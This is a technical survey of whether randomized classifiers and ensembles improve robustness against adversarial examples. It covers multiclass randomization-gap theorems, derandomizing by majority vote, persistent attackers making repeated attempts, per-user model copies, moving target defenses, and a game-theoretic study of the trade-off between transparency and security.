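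In a closed class, two classifiers that both have the lowest possible risk can't form a matching penny gap on any positive share of the data. If they did, mixing them would lower the risk further, which the theorem rules out.

Like any voting ensemble, a threshold rule can need up to M times the computation of a random draw. Some rules can stop early, as "any" does at the first positive answer, but an input that every member labels negative still needs all M runs. In the four-point example, evaluating one randomly chosen line gives a risk of 1/4 and evaluating both gives 0. With two classes, then, the argument for drawing at random is computational, since it may provide part of the benefit of a richer class of classifiers while running only one member.

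### Why the 2020 theorem reaches the opposite conclusion

Pinot and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point to the limited choice of classifiers, which explains why mixing linear classifiers can help but can't explain the 2020 theorem. In that theorem, the defender can use the sign of any continuous function. The positive regions of these functions are closed under union and intersection, because the maximum of two continuous functions is positive wherever either one is, and the minimum is positive wherever both are.

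The difference comes from the 2020 game's penalty on the attacker for each point moved. Suppose three equally likely members all classify a positive input correctly, and the attacker can fool only one at a time. Without the penalty, the attacker gains 1/3 against the mixture. The attacker's average gain against the three rules is also 1/3, with a gain of 1 against "all" and 0 against each of the other two.

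If moving the point carries a penalty of 0.3, the attacker's net gain against the mixture falls to 1/3 − 0.3, or about 0.03. Against "all" it is 0.7, and against each of the other two rules it is 0 because the attacker leaves the input alone, so the average over the three rules is about 0.23. The attacker incurs the full penalty against the mixture for a one-in-three chance of success, but moves the point against a deterministic classifier only when success is certain. The equation behind the threshold theorem therefore becomes an inequality in the mixture's favor.

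Both theorems are correct for their own games, but only the 2023 theorem fits standard two-class tests, where perturbations are free.

### Three points with three labels

In 2023, Nicolás García Trillos, Matt Jacobs and Jakwang Kim analyzed an example with three equally likely points, each with a different label. The attacker can reach a region from each point, and any two of these regions overlap, but no spot lies in all three. Dai, Ding and colleagues arrived at the same example independently that year in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*.

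The attacker can reach some spot from both the first and the second point. A deterministic classifier gives that spot only one label, so it can't protect both points. The same is true of the other two pairs, so it can protect only one of the three points, for a robust accuracy of 1/3.

A randomized classifier can instead choose between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever two regions overlap. Elsewhere in a region, it always gives the label of that region's point. The attacker's best move is to push each point into an overlap, which reduces the classifier's expected accuracy to 1/2.

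No randomized classifier can average better than 1/2. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of a correct answer at the three points under attack. At a spot reachable from points 1 and 2, the probabilities of the two labels can't sum to more than 1, so q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Adding the three inequalities gives 2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ≤ 3, so the average is at most 1/2. If all three regions shared a spot, the condition would be q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, and randomizing would not improve on the deterministic 1/3.

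Gnecco Heredia and colleagues build the optimal randomized classifier from six deterministic ones. Each ranks the three labels in a different order and, in an overlap, gives the higher-ranked label. Two members with opposite orders are enough. One ranks the labels 1, 2, 3 and protects the first point, while the other ranks them 3, 2, 1 and protects the third. The attacker can fool either member on the second point but not both at once, so that point, a third of the data, is a matching-penny input. Each member has a risk of 2/3, and the two-member formula from the previous section gives (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3)/2 = 1/2.

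This can't happen with two classes because two of any three points would share a label, and the same prediction would be correct for both.

The advantage also depends on the points' weights and the perturbation limit. Dai and colleagues show that if one point carries at least half the weight, always giving its label is optimal, so randomizing doesn't help. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best deterministic accuracy is 0.4 and the best randomized accuracy is still 0.5. Under Euclidean distance, three points that are each 1 apart produce the pattern only when the perturbation limit is between 0.5 and about 0.577. Below that range no regions overlap, and above it all three share a common area.

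### Which sets of points favor randomizing

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to any finite set of labeled points. Two points conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same spot. The best deterministic classifier protects the set of points with the greatest total weight in which no two conflict. Finding this set is a set packing problem, where each point is either included or excluded.

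The best randomized classifier solves the fractional version. It gives each point a probability q of being classified correctly under attack. These probabilities can sum to at most 1 over any group of differently labeled points that an attacker can move to the same spot. The randomization gap is the difference between the optimal randomized and deterministic accuracies under attack.

In a simple case, five equally likely points form a ring, and each conflicts only with its two neighbors. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five, because any third point would be next to one of them. A randomized classifier can protect each point with probability 1/2. The gap between them is 1/2 − 2/5 = 1/10.

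The main theorem identifies the patterns that make a gap possible. For a given set of points, some choice of weights produces a gap if and only if the set contains at least one of these:

- A group of points that all conflict with one another but have no spot that all of them can reach, as in the three-point example.
- An odd hole, which is a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of points, each in conflict only with its two neighbors.
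- An odd anti-hole, which is the reverse pattern, with each point in conflict with every other point except its two neighbors.

With two classes, none of these patterns can occur. For instance, the labels have to alternate around any ring of conflicts, so the ring has an even number of points. This gives a second proof that randomizing is unnecessary in the two-class case, at least for finite sets of points.

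Under the ℓ∞ limit that most image tests use, the first pattern can't occur either. The attacker can change each color value independently within an interval. If the intervals around several points overlap in pairs, they all share some value, and choosing a shared value for each color gives an image that the attacker can reach from every point. The three-point example therefore needs a different distance measure, such as Euclidean distance. Odd holes and anti-holes can still occur under ℓ∞.

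A set of points can contain one of the patterns and still have no gap, for example when one point's weight dominates. Checking for the patterns is computationally feasible, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conjecture that no efficient test can determine exactly which distributions have a gap. They prove that checking whether a gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

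They also show how large the gap can be. Their example has K equally likely points, one at distance 1 from the origin along each axis of a K-dimensional space, each with its own label. Any two are √2 apart, so an attacker who can move each point a Euclidean distance of up to 1/√2 can bring any two together at their midpoint, but not three. Under attack, a deterministic classifier can classify only one point correctly, for an accuracy of 1/K, while a randomized one reaches 1/2. With ten classes, the accuracies are 10% and 50%, and the gap approaches 50 percentage points as K grows.

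This example has as many classes as points and doesn't work under ℓ∞. A second construction avoids both limitations by using odd holes. Each step joins six copies of the previous conflict graph without creating three points that all conflict with one another. The gap again approaches 1/2, and the number of classes grows more slowly than the number of points. But a ring of five points becomes 233,280 points after six steps. The paper contains no experiments, and nothing suggests that natural data are arranged this way.

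### Fixing the random draws in advance

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a general way to make a randomized classifier deterministic. The defender draws its random choices t times before deployment, keeps them fixed, and labels each input by majority vote over the t resulting classifiers. The same input then always gets the same label, which Ahmadi and colleagues consider important for critical decisions.

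The vote works well on any input where the attacker can't push the chance of an error close to one half. Formally, choose a margin η and a small failure probability δ, and let |A| be the number of perturbations available to the attacker. If

t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the advance draws, the vote's adversarial risk is at most δ plus the share of inputs on which the attacker can raise the randomized classifier's error to at least 1/2 − η. If the randomized classifier has a risk of ε, that share is at most 2ε/(1 − 2η). With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1, for example, it is at most 0.25.

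The required number of copies is very large for images. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit, an attacker can change each of an image's 3,072 color values by any whole number from −8 to 8, which allows up to 17^3072 perturbations. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million copies.

A randomized ensemble with a few known members doesn't need sampling, because the defender can run every member and weight each vote by that member's probability of being sampled. The weighted vote can fail only on inputs where the attacker can fool members that together have at least half of the total probability. On each such input, the randomized ensemble's expected error under attack is at least one half, so the vote's risk is at most twice the ensemble's, for any number of classes.

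No deterministic classifier can guarantee a better factor than two. In the example with K points, the randomized risk is 1/2 and the best deterministic risk is 1 − 1/K, which is almost twice as high when K is large. The factor of two also limits the randomization gap to at most 1/2. If the randomized risk is R, the best deterministic risk is at most 2R and at most 1, so the gap is at most the smaller of R and 1 − R. The constructions from 2025 therefore come arbitrarily close to the maximum gap.

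The factor of two gives no useful bound for the CIFAR-10 ensembles in the previous section, because their risks were above one half and doubling them gives more than 1. The vote could still do well. In the comparison between BARRE and MRBoost, the draw and the vote had nearly the same accuracy under ARC.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested making the random draws in advance, using a defense called random projection filters that Dong and Xu proposed in 2023. The original defense replaces some of a network's trained filters (the small patterns the network matches against an image) with random ones, and redraws them for each answer. Ahmadi and colleagues instead trained 11 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defense. The table gives accuracy in percent.

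| | 11 networks, fixed filters | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| FGSM | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| AutoAttack | 67.0 | 65.9 |

Fixing the randomness slightly improved the scores in this test. But both columns report votes, so the test doesn't show how a vote compares with a single random draw. The 11 networks also trained with their fixed filters, which the theorem doesn't cover. The absolute figures are somewhat suspect too. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, yet both defenses scored higher under it, which suggests that the attacks were poorly adapted to these defenses.

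### The gap on real images

The multiclass gap is hard to measure directly because finding the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard. Finding the best randomized classifier is easier in principle, since a linear program can do it given a list of every group of points that an attacker can move to the same input. But with ten classes and tens of thousands of images, even listing those groups takes too much computation.

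Dai and colleagues instead computed an upper limit on the randomization gap for the full training sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with perturbations limited by Euclidean distance. They got a lower limit on the risk of any classifier, randomized or not, by solving the linear program using only groups of up to two, three or four images. They got an upper limit on the risk of the best deterministic classifier from a formula that guarantees a conflict-free set of at least a certain weight. The gap can't be larger than the difference between these two limits.

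At small perturbation limits the two were nearly equal, and Dai and colleagues expect little difference there between deterministic and randomized classifiers. The two differed clearly only at limits of about 3.0 and above on MNIST and 4.5 and above on CIFAR-10. The Carlini and Wagner tests of BAT used limits of 0.4 to 0.8. At a limit of 3 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues counted about 3 million groups of three images and 10 million groups of four, but including these groups didn't change the lower limit.

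At perturbation limits of 1.0 and 2.0 on CIFAR-10, the lowest possible risk on the training set is zero because no two images with different labels are in conflict. A deterministic classifier could therefore protect every image, and randomizing couldn't lower the risk further. Yet the best provably robust networks that Dai and colleagues found had risks of 0.6 and 0.8 at those limits. A lack of randomness can't explain this gap, and Dai and colleagues suggest that either the networks can't represent a better classifier or training fails to find one.

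A difference does seem to exist in simulated data. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of three round clusters in a plane, with centers 3 units from the origin, and compared the best possible risk with that of a natural deterministic classifier. For tight clusters, the two risks matched up to a perturbation limit of about 2.5 and differed beyond it. The geometry of the three-point example predicts this. If the centers form an equilateral triangle, they are about 5.2 units apart, so their perturbation regions begin to overlap in pairs at a limit of about 2.6, and all three overlap at 3. The deterministic classifier in this test wasn't necessarily the best one, so the true gap may be smaller than the one observed.

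*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the lower bounds to cross-entropy and other losses used in training. These bounds apply to both deterministic and randomized classifiers, so they don't show how much of the achievable robustness depends on randomizing.

The estimates for real images also treat a training set as the whole population. New images could fall between the existing ones and create conflicts that the training set lacks. Dai and colleagues measured perturbations by Euclidean distance, so their results don't directly cover the ℓ∞ limit used in most tests of randomized ensembles. Under that limit, only odd holes and anti-holes could produce a gap.

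## One attempt or many, public or secret probabilities

The earlier sections measure robust accuracy with one attempt per input, against a fresh random draw. Critics of randomized defenses object that many attackers can try again, and that even a classifier that is usually right will eventually make a mistake. Whether randomization still helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can find out which ensemble member will classify the input.

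### What repetition does

Suppose the best perturbation of an image fools members with a total probability of e. If the defender draws a new member for each attempt, the chance of at least one error in N attempts is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

With e = 1/2, an attacker who gets five attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 1/32, or about 97%. Varying the perturbation can't improve these odds, because the draws are independent and the best perturbation gives every attempt its highest chance of success.

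The defender could instead draw one member for each attacker and keep using it. An attacker whose perturbation fails would then gain nothing by repeating it, but could try a different one. On a matching-penny input, where the attacker can fool either of two members but not both with the same perturbation, trying one perturbation against each member guarantees that one of the two attempts succeeds.

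The table applies both schemes to the earlier two-classifier example, in which f₁ has a risk of 0.50, f₂ has a risk of 0.55, and 20% of the data are matching-penny inputs. It gives the percentage of inputs on which every attempt fails when the ensemble picks each classifier with probability 1/2.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 5 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw for each attempt | 57.5 | 46.3 | 36.4 | 35.0 |
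| One draw, then kept | 57.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| f₁ alone | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Mixing gains 7.5 points when the attacker has a single attempt, but a second attempt is enough to remove the gain. If the defender draws a new member for each attempt and the attacker has unlimited attempts, the ensemble resists attack only on inputs where no member is vulnerable, so it is at most as robust as its weakest member. If the defender instead keeps the same draw across attempts, the ensemble's accuracy falls to the average accuracy of its members.

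Dbouk and Shanbhag used BARRE to train an ensemble of five ResNet-20s, which had 47.4% accuracy under ARC. Unlimited attempts would lower this to about 39.8% if the defense kept the same draw throughout, and to 37.0% or less if it drew again for each attempt. A single adversarially trained network scored 42.0%.

### The persistent attacker

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) based their argument against random defenses on this effect. They call it the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker needs only one misclassification, can easily submit the same input many times, and sees only the predicted label.

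They compare a random defense with a deterministic copy, for which the defender makes the random choices once and reuses them. If the random defense labels an input correctly with probability p, so does the copy, averaged over the possible choices. The random defense labels that input correctly N times in a row with probability pᴺ, while the copy does so with probability p because it always repeats its first answer.

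This argument holds the input constant and does not cover an attacker who knows the copy's fixed choices and tailors a perturbation to them. On a matching-penny input with two equally likely members, such an attacker always fools the copy, while five attempts fool the random version at least once 97% of the time. Fixing the choices helps on inputs where only one of the two members is vulnerable.

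The main test used randomized smoothing. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies, grouped the results into votes, and calculated how often repeated votes would all be right. The random version did worse than a version with fixed noise at every vote size, including the standard size of 100 copies. The images had random noise but no perturbation designed to fool the classifier, so this test shows how a classifier's ordinary inconsistency affects its accuracy over repeated votes.

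Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixed noise makes white-box attacks easier. For smoothing, PGD did equally well against fixed and fresh noise once each vote used about five copies. The results were also nearly identical for a defense that nudges noisy images toward more typical ones. They differed for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two patterns and 88% with three.

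They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning step. Still, holding the noise fixed lowered the score by 21 points. Three noise patterns were enough to restore the full score, which is suspicious because an attacker could easily average over three. Changing the pattern between gradient steps may have disrupted PGD without making harmful perturbations rarer.

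For evaluators, Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers avoid randomness where possible and otherwise supply a deterministic version for testing. They also propose a check called Subspace Grid-sweep:

1. Choose a slice through the image with one to six dimensions.
2. Classify a grid of points in the slice, within the perturbation limit.
3. Run PGD in the same slice and compare the results.

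If the grid finds errors that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense known to obscure its gradients, PGD found 91% and the grid found 95%. A grid that finds no errors proves little, because six dimensions are a tiny part of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

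An evaluator who has all the members of a small randomized ensemble can run each of them at every grid point and calculate the expected accuracy exactly, so this check doesn't need a deterministic substitute.

### Which measure fits which use

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues accept that several independent attempts make it easier to get a single misclassification. They study expected accuracy because it measures a classifier's long-run average performance.

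That average is the right measure when each input arrives once, or when every error does about the same harm. A spammer who sends one message to a million mailboxes makes a million attempts, but the harm depends on how many messages get through. A filter that stops 70% of them would count as a complete failure if the measure were whether any message got through.

The chance of at least one error matters more when the attacker needs only one success, as with malware that has to pass a scanner once or a stranger trying to unlock a phone with a photograph. The defender can limit attempts, for example by locking an account after three failures, although an attacker with many accounts gets more tries. Storing the answer to each input stops only exact repeats, since changing one color value slightly creates a new input and a new random draw.

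### Announcing the odds

Publishing the probabilities is a separate matter from allowing repeated attempts. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) notes that, by the minimax theorem, publishing optimal probabilities is harmless in two-player zero-sum games. This doesn't necessarily hold in other games, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) points out that security games, in which a defender has to protect a set of targets, are generally not zero-sum.

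Adversarial risk defines a zero-sum game, so a defender with optimal probabilities has no reason to hide them. A defender with badly chosen probabilities may benefit from secrecy until the attacker works them out. The number of attempts also affects which probabilities are optimal. In the example above, equal probabilities are best against one attempt, but always using f₁ is best against two.

Revealing which member was drawn hurts the defender, because the attacker can then respond to a pure strategy. If a defender keeps one member for a whole session, an attacker who has all the members can submit an input on which they disagree and use the answer to narrow down which one was drawn. Once the attacker knows the member, the ensemble loses its expected matching penny gap, which is 10 points in the example.

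### A different model for each user

A random draw that stays fixed for each user can still protect other users. *What's in the box?!* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2021) proposed training several networks together so that attacks on one rarely work on another, then giving each deployment one of them at random. With four networks on CIFAR-10, perturbations made for one network reduced its accuracy to 0% but left the others with 89% to 96%. If attacker and victim each receive a random network, the victim's average accuracy is about 70%, including the quarter of cases in which both have the same network. Four adversarially trained networks averaged 56% in the same test.

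An attacker who had all four networks could fool them all with the same perturbations, reducing each one's accuracy to 0.1% or less. These networks would be almost useless as a randomized ensemble under the usual threat model. They protect a victim only as long as the attacker can't get the victim's network, whereas the equilibrium argument assumes the attacker has every network in the ensemble.

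Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, considered a seller with many customers. A malicious customer might test altered road signs on their own car, then put one up where another car will pass. With independently trained copies for CIFAR-10, 5.5–27% of the perturbations that fooled one copy also fooled another, depending on the attack. Adding a small, differently watermarked component to each copy lowered the range to 2.5–9.2%, because the component draws attacks toward weaknesses specific to that copy. This protection weakened gradually as attackers pooled more copies.

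Those rates may understate the danger, because the attacks weren't designed to transfer. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's tests, adversarially trained networks kept 74% accuracy against ordinary Carlini and Wagner perturbations made for another network, but only 8% when the attacker aimed for high-confidence errors, which generally require larger perturbations.

### Learning the defense from its answers

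An attacker who starts without the members can try to learn them. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied an attacker who sees unlimited answers from a random mix of two classifiers and fits a single classifier to them. The attacker's best fit still has an error of

Δ · min(p, 1 − p),

where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree and p is the probability of drawing the first. If two spam filters disagree on 10% of messages and the odds are even, the error is 5%.

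But two accurate filters can't disagree often, so randomizing between them protects less as they improve. In tests on Enron emails, the advantage of randomizing faded as the defender used more training data. In most of the models that Vorobeychik and Li analyzed, the defender should either pick between the two classifiers with even odds or always use the more accurate one. Even odds were best against targeted attacks, but always using the more accurate classifier was usually better against indiscriminate ones.

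Repeating a query also reveals that a defense is random. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who submitted each test input several times and discarded those with inconsistent answers, which raised the attack's success by 16.7%. An attacker might also learn the ensemble's members and their probabilities this way, but the usual threat model already assumes the attacker knows them, so the equilibrium argument still holds if the defense makes a new draw for each query.

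A moving target defense fails if the attacker can predict when it will change. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, examined Morphence, which replaces its models after a set number of queries. They submitted the same input up to 10,000 times, watched for changes in the answer, and inferred a limit of about 1,000 queries. An attacker who stays below the limit faces a deterministic defense. They also found that MTDeep, the game-based defense by Sengupta and colleagues, always chose the same model for malware detection.

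Rashid and Such recommend choosing models at prediction time, independently of what users do, partly because an adversarial example that works once may fail the next time. Their advice conflicts with that of Lucas and colleagues because the two groups count success differently. Inconsistent predictions hurt an attacker who needs the same malware to work repeatedly but help one who needs only a single success.

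### A game over whole models

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked whether a defender should reveal that a model is defended against adversarial examples. In their game, the attacker can't inspect or query the target model, so it prepares perturbations on a substitute. In tests with nine attacks and 181 models, the attacks generally worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. The attacker therefore wants to match the defender's choice, as in matching pennies.

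The table gives the target's error rate in percent for one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM.

| | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16 | 30.01 | 85.55 | 15.68 |
| Defended substitute | 34.84 | 36.41 | 29.82 | 29.47 |

On CIFAR-10, the defended target makes fewer errors whichever substitute the attacker uses. The equilibrium is therefore pure, with both sides using defended models. On ImageNet, the better target depends on the substitute. If the defender uses an undefended model with probability q, the two substitutes are equally effective when

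58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. The undefended model is worth using 21.5% of the time only because it is more accurate without an attack. Undefended ImageNet models then had an average error rate of 24.22%, compared with 28.34% for defended ones. If the payoffs counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model would be better against both substitutes.

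A defender who has to reveal which type of model is in use does best with a defended model, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. That is 0.34 points higher than when the type can be kept secret, and Fenaux and colleagues count this difference as the cost of transparency. They found a difference in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, ranging from 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the difference was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

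Their transparent defender, however, can't commit to a mixed strategy. A defender who announced the 21.5% probability and hid only the result of the draw would keep the error rate at 36.07%. The measured increase in error therefore comes from revealing which model is used.

The 21.5% also can't be used to estimate the odds in a randomized ensemble, because each payoff is an average over many images and models, and the attacker in that game has only two options. A white-box attacker on an ensemble can search for a perturbation to each image that fools the defended and undefended members together. An undefended member is also easy to fool on almost every image, which is the weakness the second network gave BAT.
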